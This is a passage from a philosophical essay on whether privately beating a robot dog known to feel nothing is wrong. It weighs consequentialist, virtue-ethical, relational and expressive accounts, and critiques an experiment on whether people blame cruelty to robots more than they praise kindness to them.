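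The broad rule has some advantages even if mistreating robots doesn't make people cruel. Parents can teach it to a two-year-old without explaining what sentience is. It would also protect any robots that turned out to feel pain, as long as they showed it. But it would deprive people like the owner of some enjoyment, and it is hard to say where the rule should stop. Children hit donkey-shaped piñatas, and actors pretend to torture one another on stage. A sensible version would have to permit both, perhaps by covering only much closer imitations of suffering than a piñata and by exempting anything done with the consent of those involved.

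We could also keep the broad rule but add an exception for adults who are certain that the thing can't feel and that beating it won't change them. The usual objection is that people will abuse the exception. A man who badly wants to beat something has a motive to decide that it won't change him, just as a man who wants to drive home has a motive to decide that he is sober. This is a good reason not to let people judge for themselves, but only if beating robots does change how adults treat others. If it hardly ever does, an exception for adults with toys that plainly can't feel would do little harm.

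Rule consequentialism can therefore condemn the private case, but whether it does depends largely on the same missing evidence. We would need to know the average effect on everyone who might beat robots, rather than the effect on this owner, and nobody knows either. Smart also objected that following a generally useful rule when we know that breaking it would do more good is "rule worship". The owner could say that he is being asked to give up a harmless pleasure because other people can't be trusted with it. Many good laws restrict people for that reason, including speed limits on empty roads, but we wouldn't call a man cruel for breaking those limits.

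### An owner whom it does not change

Even with solid evidence of an average effect, we wouldn't know what to say about a particular owner. An average of 0.078 could mean that violent games make every player very slightly more aggressive, or it could equally mean that they have no effect on most players and a larger one on a few. Suppose that a man has beaten a robot dog every Sunday for thirty years and has been gentle with his children and his real dog throughout. He may have been taking a risk when he started, but by now he has excellent evidence that he isn't. Unless we appeal to a general rule, the cruel habits argument gives us no reason to object to next Sunday's beating.

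Someone who insists, whatever the evidence, that beating a robot must have hardened a man in some way that hasn't shown yet is no longer predicting how he will behave. More likely, they have already decided that the beatings are wrong and are looking for a victim to explain why.

The argument can fail even if beating a robot does harden its owner. Suppose an owner knows he has an hour to live, and he will not meet another person or animal before he dies. He spends the hour beating his robot dog and loses whatever sympathy he had, but he endangers nobody. If the beating would have been wrong when he had thirty years to live, it is hard to believe that it is acceptable because he is dying.

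## Does the act show bad character, and does that make it wrong?

If a robot dog's owner has an hour to live and will see nobody else before he dies, he can't endanger anyone by beating it. Anyone who still condemns him must object to his character or to the act itself, regardless of its consequences. Virtue ethicists can object in this way because they begin by asking what kind of person would do such a thing.

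Sparrow answers that only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot. He thinks a vice consists of characteristic thoughts, feelings and fantasies as well as actions towards others. A man who enjoys imagining his neighbour's bankruptcy is being spiteful, even if the neighbour is solvent and unaware of it. Similarly, the owner can be cruel even if beating the robot harms no one else and makes him no more likely to harm anyone later. If his cruelty makes the beating wrong, claim 2 is false, because the act is wrong without wronging or harming anyone else.

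Moore and Hurka also objected to the owner's state of mind, but they treated it as a bad result to weigh against other results. A virtue ethicist doesn't have to say how much real pain would be worth causing to stop the owner from enjoying himself.

Sparrow gives another example of a vice that seems to need no victim. A man is always polite to his white robot butler, but he swears at his black one and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will call this racist and wrong. Even if the man knows that neither robot has feelings, it is hard to see how that would excuse him. But racism involves contempt for a group of real people, which he can express even by hitting a robot. Cruelty seems more closely tied to suffering, so the example doesn't settle whether the dog's owner is cruel.

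### From a cruel man to a wrong act

Sparrow's remark is about the man, so we need a further step to judge the beating. Michael Slote's "agent-based" virtue ethics connects the two most directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an act is wrong if it comes from a bad motive, or from one that isn't good enough. Malice is a bad motive, so on this view the beating is wrong if the owner acts from malice.

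The two owners described earlier behave identically, but one is excited by picturing a real dog in agony and the other just likes hitting things that break. On Slote's theory, the first owner acts wrongly, while the second shows no malice that would make his act wrong. The first owner's act could even stop being wrong halfway through, if his attention shifted from the imagined dog to the breaking plastic.

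Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. The test depends on an ideal person's character rather than the actual owner's. A kind and sensible person would presumably not spend a free hour clubbing something that cowers and cries out, whatever she was thinking about, so the beating fails the test for both owners.

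However, the verdict depends on how we describe the act. Van Zyl (2009), in *Accidental Rightness*, imagines Joe, a doctor who saves a choking diner only to impress the people in the restaurant. A virtuous person would help a choking man, but she wouldn't save a life to show off, so Hursthouse's test seems to imply both that Joe acted rightly and that he didn't. The same problem arises with the robot. A virtuous person might well break a machine she owned, such as an old hard drive, but she wouldn't beat a pleading creature for fun. The disagreement about the private case is largely over which of these descriptions matters.

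Hursthouse's test also needs a way to distinguish wrong acts from acts that virtuous people merely don't do, such as watching game shows all day. Linda Zagzebski, another agent-based theorist, adds the condition that a practically wise person would feel guilty if she did the act. This improves the test but doesn't settle whether mistreating the robot is wrong, because someone can feel guilty about throwing out an old teddy bear while knowing that there is nothing to feel guilty about. We would still have to ask whether a wise person would take her guilt about the robot seriously.

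That depends on what reason she has to leave the robot alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an honest person not only tells the truth but also treats "That would be a lie" as a strong reason not to say something. The corresponding reason here would be "That would be cruel". If mistreating the robot would not be cruel, and she just wouldn't enjoy it, she has no more ground for criticising the owner than for criticising someone who likes olives when she doesn't.

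### Cruelty without suffering

Cruelty usually means wanting others to suffer, or not minding if they do. The owner knows that the robot dog can't suffer. He may even have paid much more for it than a shelter dog costs because he would never hurt a real dog, which is to his credit.

Sparrow concedes that cruelty to a robot can never hurt it, but he thinks this hardly matters. We judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, even when the attempt was too incompetent to work. The failure is not evidence that the would-be murderer had good motives. Likewise, he argues, cruelty that is bound to fail still expresses a cruel disposition.

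This comparison works for an owner who wrongly believes that his robot feels pain, but not for the owner in the private case, who isn't trying to hurt anything. A man who stabs a corpse, believing it is his sleeping enemy, has attempted murder. A medical student who cuts into the same corpse has not, because she knows it is dead. The owner is like the student, because he knows that his robot feels nothing.

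But he differs from her in what he enjoys, and this gives Sparrow a better reply. If fantasies can be part of a vice, the owner may be cruel because he enjoys pretending to cause agony, even though he knows the agony isn't real. This reply also applies to many other people, though. Sparrow accepts that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical, and he says that someone who enjoys poring over true-crime accounts of rape and murder may be vicious. The "may" is important, because many readers like murder stories for the mystery, and some people play a villain in a video game for the dialogue. The owner has less of an excuse, since a beating offers no story to enjoy. Still, whether he is cruel depends on what he likes about the cowering, and Sparrow hasn't shown that only a cruel person would enjoy it.

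A single beating is also weak evidence of someone's character. A virtue is a settled disposition that affects what a person notices, wants, feels and does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reckless to attribute one to somebody on the basis of a single act, especially without knowing their reasons. We should presumably be as careful about attributing vices. The owner planned his purchase, so he didn't just lose his temper, but he might have been curious, drunk, or preparing to write a horror film.

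A virtue ethicist could accuse the owner of a vice other than cruelty. In Sparrow's version of the case, the man grows more and more enraged, and uncontrolled anger is a fault whether or not anybody suffers from it. But a man who flies into the same rage at his printer has the same fault, so this doesn't explain why it matters that the robot resembles a dog. The charge of uncontrolled anger also doesn't apply to an owner who beats his robot calmly and methodically, though he seems, if anything, worse.

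Another way to answer the objection is to deny that the owner's knowledge makes a difference, as Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) do in *Sympathy for Dolores*. (Dolores is a robot in the television series *Westworld*.) They argue that character consists largely of habits of feeling and behaviour that operate before we stop to think. A sufficiently lifelike robot triggers the same habits as a living creature, even when we remind ourselves that it is a machine. They consider the objection that anyone with a little practical wisdom can tell a robot from a sentient being. They reply that practical wisdom involves our feelings and develops together with compassion and empathy, so we can't act against our sympathies without damaging our judgment.

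Knowing the facts plausibly doesn't stop us from feeling pity. But if a man is right that his pity has no object, overriding it isn't obviously a vice, just as it isn't a vice to ride a roller coaster despite one's fear. Cappuccio and colleagues give two reasons for calling it a vice. The first, which comes from Sparrow, is that the abuse reveals a defect the abuser already has. The second is that abuse reinforces his bad traits and sets an example that others may copy. They mostly discuss the second reason, which is close to the cruel habits argument, and they acknowledge that evidence on the long-term effects is lacking. Only the first reason applies when a dying man beats a robot in secret, since nobody can copy him and he has no time to acquire a habit.

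### A bad man or a wrong act?

Even if the owner is cruel, it may follow only that he is a bad man, since people with bad motives often do nothing wrong. Mill held that someone who saves a person from drowning does the right thing, even if he is only hoping for a reward. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of a man who pays a debt only because he fears being sued. The man deserves no praise, but he still did the right thing.

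Revealing a fault doesn't make an act wrong either. A man who turns pale when he hears of a friend's promotion reveals his envy, but turning pale isn't wrong. Apart from his motive, the robot's owner is just hitting a machine that belongs to him. An engineer might hit the same machine just as hard to test its joints, and nobody would call that wrong in itself. So the private beating is wrong only if a motive can make an act wrong.

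Slote thinks a bad motive can make an act wrong. He considers a prosecutor who believes a defendant is guilty but prosecutes him out of malice. Slote says the prosecutor acts wrongly, although he is doing his duty. According to Hurka, Sidgwick's malicious prosecutor could act rightly. Slote's view is awkward because it seems to leave a prosecutor who can't get rid of his malice with nothing right to do, since he does wrong if he brings the case and neglects his duty if he drops it.

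The robot's owner, by contrast, has no duty to beat the dog, so he can avoid acting from malice by putting down the bat, and nobody will be worse off. The standard counterexample to Slote's theory therefore doesn't count directly against its verdict on the private case. But it still casts doubt on the theory behind that verdict. *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* examines recent attempts to explain, within agent-based ethics, how someone can do the right thing from a vicious motive, and finds them inadequate.

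Van Zyl argues that the two sides are mostly using the word "right" differently. When Slote and Hursthouse call an act right, they tend to mean that it is good or admirable. Mill, Kant and Ross mean that it is what the person ought to do. Joe's rescue is what he ought to do, but it isn't good or admirable. *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics* (2011) goes further and argues that Slote has no account of right action if "right" means permissible or obligatory.

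If that is correct, a virtue ethicist may be able to say that the owner acts badly without saying that he does anything impermissible. She could then resolve the conflict among the four claims by keeping claim 2, that an act is wrong only if it wrongs or harms someone other than the agent, and giving up claim 1, that the owner's act is wrong. She could also explain why so many people accept claim 1. They rightly think badly of the man, and "that's wrong" is the natural way to say so.

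Many virtue ethicists would not see this as a retreat. Talbot Brewer, for example, thinks they should not try to give an account of right action, because the idea of moral duty belongs to a legalistic picture of ethics that they have good reason to reject. Van Zyl disagrees because she thinks we need to talk about obligation whenever somebody has a claim on us. If a mother fails to feed her son, he can complain both that she is a bad mother and that she has wronged *him*, and no description of her character captures the second complaint.

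Van Zyl is more sympathetic to judging an act without appeal to obligation when nobody has a claim on the person acting. She isn't sure that Joe, who is eating while a man chokes, has an obligation to help this particular man, but she finds it plausible that refusing would be callous. Nobody has a claim on the robot's owner either, so perhaps the only objection to him is that he is cruel. But it is callous for Joe to go on eating because the man badly needs help, whereas the robot doesn't need anything.

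Sparrow could argue better from the man's bad character to the wrongness of his act by pointing out that some acts are partly defined by their motives. Nobody can gloat or take revenge out of kindness. A man gloating alone in his study over a rival's divorce is doing something he could stop doing, and he can reasonably be ashamed of it afterward. If beating a robot for the pleasure of seeing it cower is an act of this kind, we can't condemn the motive without also condemning the act. The engineer who makes the same movements to test the robot's joints is performing a different act.

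This argument gives a coherent reason to call the beating wrong without a victim, but it doesn't make the beating very wrong. Most people regard private gloating over a rival's divorce as a fairly small failing, even though the rival's misfortune, unlike the robot's, is real.

### Which things the virtues apply to

Even if an act can be wrong because it is vicious, we still need to know what we can be vicious towards. Christine Swanton's version of virtue ethics, also described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives each virtue a "field". The field of courage is what might harm us, and the field of generosity is the sharing of our time, talents and property. A natural field for compassion is the suffering of others. If that is its field, the owner doesn't fail in compassion, because there is no suffering for him to respond to. We could widen the field to include things that only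 seem to suffer, but we would need a reason.

Coeckelbergh raised this problem in 2010. He argued that virtue ethics requires us to be compassionate but doesn't specify towards what. If the answer is beings that can feel, then the robot's moral standing depends on its properties, as it does in deontology and utilitarianism, and the robot doesn't have the right ones.

Cappuccio and colleagues answer with a theory of social recognition, which holds that people form their sense of who they are partly through how others acknowledge them. A man knows himself as a son or an employee because other people treat him as one. Most machines play no part in this, but engineers design social robots to respond to their users as people, by greeting them, following them and showing what looks like loyalty. Users tend to respond to the robots as people in return. Only the user feels anything in this relationship,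 but Cappuccio and colleagues think this doesn't matter, because the user's feelings are real.

They worry especially about how being a robot's master affects people. Anyone who buys a robot gets complete authority over something that seems intelligent, without needing the wisdom or accountability that authority over people is supposed to require. The robot never judges its owner or objects. They think this could, in one respect, corrupt the owner more than owning human slaves would, because a slave's presence ought at least to trouble the owner's conscience.

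This suggests that a love of domination may be a better charge against the owner than cruelty. When the dog cowers, it behaves as if it acknowledged his power, and perhaps he enjoys that. Someone who loves domination wants others to submit, whether or not they suffer. This would also explain why the printer is different, since a printer doesn't beg. But the owner knows that the dog isn't really submitting. He is like a vain man who plays himself recorded applause every evening, whom we are more likely to find pathetic than wicked.

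The recognition theory has trouble with a man who buys a robot only to destroy it. Cappuccio and colleagues say that we shouldn't think badly of a worker who kicks robots to test their balance, or who dismantles old ones, because he has never formed a social relationship with them and his job requires him not to. If the owner takes the dog out of its box and immediately picks up the bat, he has hardly formed a relationship with it either. The theory then gives weaker grounds for criticizing the owner in the private case than for criticizing someone who turns on a robot he has lived with for years. They could reply that a blow and a whimper are enough of a relationship, but then it is less clear why the worker is exempt, since his reason for kicking the robots doesn't explain why their staggering has no social meaning for him.

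They don't think their theory supports a ban. They say it is not meant to censor what adults freely choose to do with robots in private, even if those choices might corrupt them, and they expect good examples to work better than prohibitions. Their verdicts depend heavily on context. They think a man who collects sex robots to rape and torture them is almost certainly vicious, but that we should judge a patient differently if he does the same things in a supervised programme to overcome his violent tendencies.

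The theory still depends partly on the robot's properties. To enter into this sort of relationship, something must be able to greet, follow and cower, or at least people must see it as doing so. Cappuccio and colleagues allow that we can anthropomorphise virtually anything, so a man who names his car and thrashes it with a branch when it won't start may be a borderline case. This doesn't seem very damaging to the theory. Virtue ethicists have to know something about the things people act on, since it isn't kind to give peanuts to a child with a nut allergy. They can reasonably say that outward behaviour matters to one question and sentience to another, but they need to explain why. Sparrow especially needs to, because he thinks that a robot's lack of feeling rules out kindness towards it but not cruelty.

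### Kindness to robots

Sparrow thinks people can show real vices in how they treat robots, but not real virtues. If a woman remembers to pat her robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and always speaks to it gently, he doesn't think she is doing anything admirable. He allows that practising on a robot might help someone become kind, but he doesn't count the practice itself as kindness.

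Sparrow gives two arguments for this. The first is that we are right to be more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. Aristotle observed that there are many ways to go wrong and few ways to go right, so something that looks like a virtue is more likely to be a sham. Overlooking a vice is also a more serious mistake than overlooking a virtue, because a cruel person who goes unnoticed can go on doing damage, while a kind person will probably stay kind anyway. Sparrow thinks this is why we consider attempted murder nearly as bad as murder, but don't consider an attempt to help nearly as good as helping. If somebody's efforts to help are hopeless enough, we begin to doubt that they cared very much, because people who care take the trouble to find out what would work.

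By Sparrow's own account, this shows only that kindness to a robot deserves less credit than kindness to a dog. To show that it deserves none, he turns to practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought every virtue required. Practical wisdom includes knowing what makes a life go well, which aims to pursue in a given situation, and enough about how the world works to achieve them. Kindness aims at the welfare of others, and a practically wise person would know that a robot has no welfare, so patting it does nothing to achieve that aim. Vice doesn't require practical wisdom, since people who lack it can be just as cruel as anyone else, though less effectively.

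Sparrow makes two exceptions. Someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be responding to what the robot represents, and her wince can be evidence of real concern for dogs. And if she reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog, her kindness to it may be real. Sparrow doubts that anyone will soon build a robot that could fool a sensible person for more than a moment in ordinary circumstances.

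Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, attacks both arguments. He says that even if people are quicker to condemn than to praise, it doesn't follow that they should be. Perhaps they should try harder to praise kindness, including kindness to robots, because praise helps people become virtuous. This is a fair reply to a claim about our habits, but Sparrow also gave reasons for those habits, including the sensible one that a cruel person might otherwise go unnoticed.

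Coeckelbergh replies to the second argument that if ignorance of how the world works is a barrier to virtue, it should also be a barrier to vice. To do wrong deliberately, a person has to understand what he is doing, how to do it and why it isn't good. If he doesn't know these things, he has perhaps picked up a bad habit, but he is probably not vicious.

This is the most important of Coeckelbergh's points for the private case, though it doesn't show that the owner is ignorant. He knows that the dog can't suffer, just as the woman may know that hers can't enjoy its walk. If she does know, she doesn't lack practical wisdom but is playing, as he is. Sparrow says that her play isn't kindness because it can't benefit anyone, and a critic can use the same reasoning to answer that the owner's play isn't cruelty, since it can't hurt anyone.

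Sparrow needs a difference between kindness and cruelty that doesn't depend on what the kind or cruel person knows. He could say that kindness has to do some good, or at least aim to, while cruelty requires only enjoying the thought of harm. This has some plausibility, since daydreaming about giving money away doesn't make anyone generous, but a man who enjoys imagining his neighbour's ruin is already spiteful. On this view, the asymmetry isn't specific to robots. It also means that whether the owner is cruel depends on whether the owner enjoys the thought of harm, and we can't tell that from the blows alone.

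Coeckelbergh compares kindness to a robot with a pilot's training in a flight simulator. The pilot acquires real skills even though the aeroplane isn't real, so someone who is kind to a robot could be training in real kindness. Sparrow can accept this, because he never denied that people might learn kindness this way. Someone who practises on a robot may be learning to be kind without having been kind to anyone, just as a pilot in a simulator may be learning to fly without having carried any passengers.

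Coeckelbergh also imagines someone so isolated that she can't affect the world at all, and he doubts that it would even make sense to call her virtuous. The owner with an hour to live can affect the world almost as little. If virtue must have consequences to mean anything, Sparrow has to explain why vice doesn't have to. One could condemn the owner because he would hurt a real dog if he had one, but that may not be true of him. If it is true, we are condemning him for what he would do in other circumstances, not for what he is doing to the robot.

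Finally, Coeckelbergh objects that people turned to virtue ethics to judge how we treat robots without first settling what robots are, yet Sparrow's case against kindness depends on robots lacking feelings. Coeckelbergh also asks who decides what a robot really is, given that companies sell robots as "friends" and powerful groups have often been wrong about the needs of people they excluded. That question is a good reason to be careful about sophisticated machines, but it doesn't help with the private case, which assumes that the robot feels nothing.

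### An experiment on the asymmetry

Sparrow had not tested how many people share his reactions, although audiences at his talks seemed to share them. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) report the first experiment on the question in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 40 short stories about people and robots, at ten levels of moral permissibility. In a story at the lowest level, a man rapes a humanoid robot that cries and resists. In one near the middle, a man asks his robot about the weather and decides to take an umbrella. In one at the highest level, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

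Wang and colleagues recruited American adults online and analysed the answers of 146. Each participant read four stories from a single level, one for each of the classical virtues of prudence, justice, courage and temperance. They rated the character in each story on 24 statements about virtue, then answered three questions about whether the behaviour was permissible. The researchers plotted the virtue ratings against the permissibility ratings and looked for the best-fitting curve, which should bend if people condemn cruelty to robots more strongly than they praise kindness.

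This table gives the share of the variation in each virtue rating that four of the curves account for, adjusted for the number of terms in the curve:

| Curve | Courage | Temperance | Prudence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.489 | 0.442 | 0.426 | 0.447 |
| Quadratic | 0.492 | 0.447 | 0.429 | 0.449 |
| Cubic | 0.545 | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
| Logarithmic | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.376 | 0.389 |

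The cubic fitted best for every virtue and accounted for about half of the variation. Wang and colleagues regard a cubic as symmetrical, so they concluded that participants had praised kind behaviour as much as they had condemned cruel behaviour, and that the results did not support Sparrow's hypothesis.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. Every cubic is symmetrical in the sense that it looks the same after a half-turn about its centre. For praise and blame to balance, the centre also has to lie at behaviour that is morally neutral, and the researchers plot the curves without testing where their centres are. If the centre were at 7 on the ten-point scale, the curve could fall much further below neutral than it rose above it. The cubic's lead is also modest, at between 0.05 and 0.07 over a straight line. A better argument for their conclusion is that the quadratic,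 which has a single bend like the one they draw for Sparrow's hypothesis, hardly improves on the straight line at all. (They classify the quadratic as symmetrical too, which is odd for that reason.)

But the permissibility scale was too unreliable to show much either way. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to a scale's questions are with one another, was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The virtue scales all scored at least 0.94. The three permissibility questions asked how permissible or impermissible, how right or wrong, and how worthy of blame or praise the behaviour was, but the answer options ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Participants may therefore have read the scale in opposite directions. That much noise in one of the two measurements could easily have hidden a real bend.

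If people blame cruelty to robots more than they praise kindness to them, this asymmetry would affect both their permissibility ratings and their virtue ratings. Some of it could then cancel out when we plot one set of ratings against the other.

The stories don't isolate the treatment of robots either. In some of the bad ones a person gets hurt, such as a worker injured after a man removes a robot's safety limits. In one of the best, a customer insists on paying for his shopping after a robot cashier malfunctions. Several of the robots cry or express gratitude, so participants may have pictured machines that could feel, while Sparrow's claim is about machines that can't. The virtue statements, which the researchers adapted from an existing questionnaire, cover traits such as setting challenging goals and working well in a team, and none mentions cruelty. The researchers acknowledge that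 people seem to have rated the characters simply as good or bad, since all 24 statements measured a single factor.

Even a flawless experiment would measure only how observers rate people who mistreat robots or are kind to them. Sparrow's main claim is that we *should* withhold praise from the woman with the robot dog, and Coeckelbergh's is that we should praise her more. If nine people in ten admired her, Sparrow could no longer say that his reaction is reasonably widely shared, but he could still think the nine were mistaken.

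## Do relationships or the meaning of the act make it wrong?

A virtue ethicist who condemns the private beating has to know what the owner enjoys about it, and watching the beating isn't enough to tell. Two other accounts don't require that knowledge. According to the relational view, the way people live with a robot can give it moral standing even if it feels nothing. According to the expressive account, mistreating a robot can insult the people it represents.

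### The case against looking inside

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, describe the usual way of deciding who has moral standing as a short argument, which they call the "properties approach":

1. Having property P is enough for moral status S.
2. This entity has property P.
3. So this entity has moral status S.

Even if all sentient beings have moral standing, it doesn't follow that a robot dog lacks it. Someone who wants to exclude the robot dog because it isn't sentient must also claim that *only* sentient beings have moral standing, which is harder to defend than the claim that all of them do.

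The approach has other difficulties. Singer, Regan and Kant each chose a different property, and Coeckelbergh thinks we can't be certain which of them is right or which beings have the property. Some human beings also lack the more demanding properties. A newborn baby can't reason, but nobody thinks we may treat it as a thing.

The dispute between Singer, Regan and Kant hardly matters for the robot dog, which has none of the properties they propose. Nobody has to prove that it feels nothing, because that is stipulated. The baby is a problem for Kant but not for Singer, since babies feel pain. A defender of claim 3, that nothing can wrong or harm the robot, could therefore admit all these difficulties.

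Coeckelbergh also objects to the gap between what people believe about robots and how they treat them. People who play with Pleo, a robot dinosaur, or Paro, a robot seal used in caring for the elderly, usually know that they are dealing with a machine, but they still stroke it, talk to it and take care not to drop it. If "mere machine" is the only correct way to see a robot, Coeckelbergh argues, we have to dismiss these people as childish or ignorant. But a defender of the properties approach doesn't have to dismiss them. A widow who says goodnight to her husband's photograph knows that it is only a photograph, and we can respect what she does without thinking that anyone owes the photograph anything.

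### Standing that grows out of a relation

On the relational view, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh claim, we are already treating an entity as someone or as something when we ask whether it deserves respect. We then find properties to justify that treatment, rather than respecting the entity because we first found that it had the right properties. A family that takes in a stray dog, for example, makes room for it without waiting for proof that it is sentient.

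Nyholm, whose reply they quote, grants that people probably do usually proceed this way, but he denies that this makes a being's mental properties unimportant in deciding how we should treat it. He seems to be right, because even if the family never thought about the dog's capacity for pain, its pain could still be the best reason not to kick it.

Coeckelbergh thinks wider social relations matter as well as the relation between one person and one robot. In his view, how a robot appears to its owner also depends on whether people around the owner call robots "it" or "he", on the technology of the time, and on the religion and customs of the society. More recently he has argued that language helps to create moral status when people declare that something has it, much as a registrar's words help to marry two people.

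Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a twentieth-century French philosopher who held that ethics comes before any theory of what things are. Suppose a distressed stranger stops you in the street. According to Levinas, her "face", meaning the way she confronts you rather than her features, calls for a response before you have classified her as a rational being or inferred that you have duties to her. He holds that you are responsible for how you respond, even if you walk past.

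Levinas thought that only human beings could confront us in this way. Gunkel asks whether animals and machines could too. Coeckelbergh thinks we can answer only by paying attention to how people experience particular robots. He doubts that a robot will ever be an "other" in Levinas's full sense, but he allows that one could be something between that and a mere machine. Neither Gunkel nor Coeckelbergh is an ethical behaviourist like Danaher, because neither requires a robot to pass a behavioural test.

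### An owner who feels only contempt

In the private case, the robot's only close relationship is with a man who bought it to beat it. If its moral standing depends on his attitude, it has none, and he can make sure of this by despising it from the start. It would be absurd if he could escape an obligation this way, since a slave owner's contempt for his slaves doesn't reduce what he owes them.

A follower of Levinas can say that the cowering robot dog calls on its owner, just as a stranger in the street calls on you whether or not you care about her. The cases differ because you ignore somebody when you walk past the stranger, whereas the dog isn't hoping for anything. It has a "face" only if it appears that way to someone, and the owner is the only one there. An LSE Blogs review of one of Gunkel's books makes a related point, that his approach still needs a human being to experience the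 "other".

Perhaps the owner does experience an appeal from the robot. One man might feel a moment's pity before he hits it and suppress the feeling, while another sees only moving plastic. If the wrong lies in refusing an appeal, it seems that only the first man does wrong, because the second never received one. This is odd, because many people would think worse of the second man.

Society's attitude might count instead of the owner's. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe moral status as a social fact. One person can't change it just by thinking differently, as one person can't make a banknote worthless by despising it. But this protects the robot only if society already gives robots some standing, and Coeckelbergh himself says modern culture hardly allows us to see them as more than things. The verdict on the owner might be different in a society that treated robot dogs as family.

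Coeckelbergh might prefer not to talk about the robot's status. He says the moral quality of the relation is what matters, and a relation made up of blows and whimpers sounds like a bad one. But it is hard to say what is bad about it without mentioning the dog's suffering, the man's cruelty or the effect on somebody else. Coeckelbergh insists that some ways of seeing a robot are better than others, but he thinks we have to judge this in particular situations, and he gives no reason that would settle this one.

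The relational view looks stronger when somebody has lived with the robot. Suppose a widow has talked to her robot dog every evening for ten years, and her nephew smashes it. He obviously wrongs her. To test whether he also wrongs the robot, suppose instead that he smashes it after she has died, and that nobody else ever cared about it. A real dog would still have a claim not to be beaten after her death. But if the robot's moral standing came from her affection, it is hard to see why it would still have any, except perhaps because of a duty to respect what mattered to her.

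### Standing that depends on us

Several critics, including Müller, object that the relational view leads to relativism, because moral standing will vary between societies. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that this doesn't make every standard acceptable. They quote Robert Scott, who thought relativism meant that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them, and they add that social facts have some stability.

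Stability doesn't answer the complaint, because the low standing of slaves was a stable social fact in many societies for centuries, and their owners still wronged them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh point out that people have also used properties such as rationality to justify abuse. But an abolitionist could answer that slaves were as rational as their owners, whatever anyone thought of them. Someone who derives moral standing from relations can say that those relations ought to have changed, but will find it harder to say that the slaves had full moral standing all along. *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021) finds the relational turn unmotivated and its consequences highly problematic, although it concedes that our limited knowledge of other beings' moral status raises problems.

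Sætra (2021) argues in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* that the relational view is really a properties approach, because how we relate to things depends on what they are like. Nobody would pity the robot dog if it looked and behaved like a printer. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to exclude properties, but that they consider them as they appear to us in a social setting rather than as they are in themselves.

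This makes the view consistent, but it lets whoever controls a robot's appearance change how wrong it is to mistreat it. A manufacturer can make a robot more pitiable by adding a whimper, and a customer can make it less pitiable by turning down the volume. Yet a dog whose vocal cords have been cut to stop it barking still has the same claim not to be hit. A defender of the relational view could reply that our relation to a robot includes knowing who made it whimper and why, so we can discount a sales trick. But the most important thing we know about the whimper is that the robot feels no pain, so what the robot feels would matter after all.

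Sætra also doubts that the relational view helps non-humans as much as its defenders hope. He argues that it avoids the belief that only humans matter but still assumes that other things get their value from humans. This may be acceptable for a robot that feels nothing, since it has no point of view for us to overlook, but it is a much worse fault in an account of what we owe to animals.

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, object to the whole debate. They agree with Coeckelbergh that people and technology are bound up with each other, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They think a robot is part of how people deal with the world, much as a cane extends a blind person's body, so it isn't the kind of thing that could have rights or be denied them. They argue that discussing its rights distracts from the people whom AI already harms through bias, exploited labour and loss of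 privacy. They particularly dislike lists that put robots beside slaves and women as excluded groups, which they think dehumanise the people listed. *Debunking Robot Rights* calls the idea of robot rights a "smoke screen".

Sætra criticizes the relational view, but he rejects the assumption that all research should go to the problems the critics consider more important. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also regard their approach as a way of examining how people treat one another. Even if the charge of distraction is fair, it concerns how philosophers spend their time and doesn't settle whether it is wrong to beat a robot.

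Another argument from Birhane and van Dijk comes closer to settling the question. They compare the robot to the actor in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who pretended to be in pain while volunteers believed they were giving him electric shocks. The volunteers did the actor no injustice, but some were haunted by what they thought they had done, and one had nightmares about having killed him. Birhane and van Dijk say that, similarly, the only possible victim of mistreating a robot is the person who does it, or perhaps society if the practice becomes common. Even this description doesn't fit the private case very well, because Milgram's volunteers thought the pain was real, whereas the robot's owner knows it isn't.

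They agree that we should take care of artefacts, partly out of respect for the people who worked to make them. But this applies equally to a printer, as does Kant's point about waste.

### Insulting people through a robot

The expressive account can explain why a robot differs from a printer. Sparrow (2018), in *What Robots Represent and Why it Matters, with Robert Sparrow*, calls robots "machines with meaning". People readily attribute gender to them, calling the same robot male if it holds a shovel and female if it holds a mop. *Do robots have race* argues that robots would also have a race if people treated them as having one, and *Robotics has a race problem* cites research suggesting that people do.

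In this way, the man who is polite to his white robot butler but beats his black one, which works just as well, can express contempt for black people. The robot's role as a servant makes the scene uglier because it recalls slavery.

Sparrow describes a real robot called Rastus, "the mechanical man", which he dates to the 1940s. It was a racist caricature of a black man, and its performances involved shooting an apple off its head. Louis Chude-Sokei and Simone Browne argue that it served to reassure white workers that they would keep their racial privilege even if they lost their jobs. Although Rastus felt nothing, black Americans had good reason to find the show insulting.

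*Robots, rape, and representation* (Sparrow, 2017) applies this idea to sex robots. Sparrow argues that abusing a robot, when it represents abusing a woman, expresses disrespect for women even if it never leads anyone to commit a crime. He also thinks the act endorses what it represents, which connects the abuser with the real crime in a way he finds hard to define but compares to complicity.

Sparrow argues that the community determines what an act represents, much as the speakers of a language determine what its words mean. The butlers' owner therefore can't defend himself by saying that he sees them only as appliances in two colours. To consult the community, Sparrow considers asking either what most people would actually conclude if they learned of the act or what a well-informed and careful member of the community would conclude. The two answers sometimes differ, but they would probably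 be the same for the butlers.

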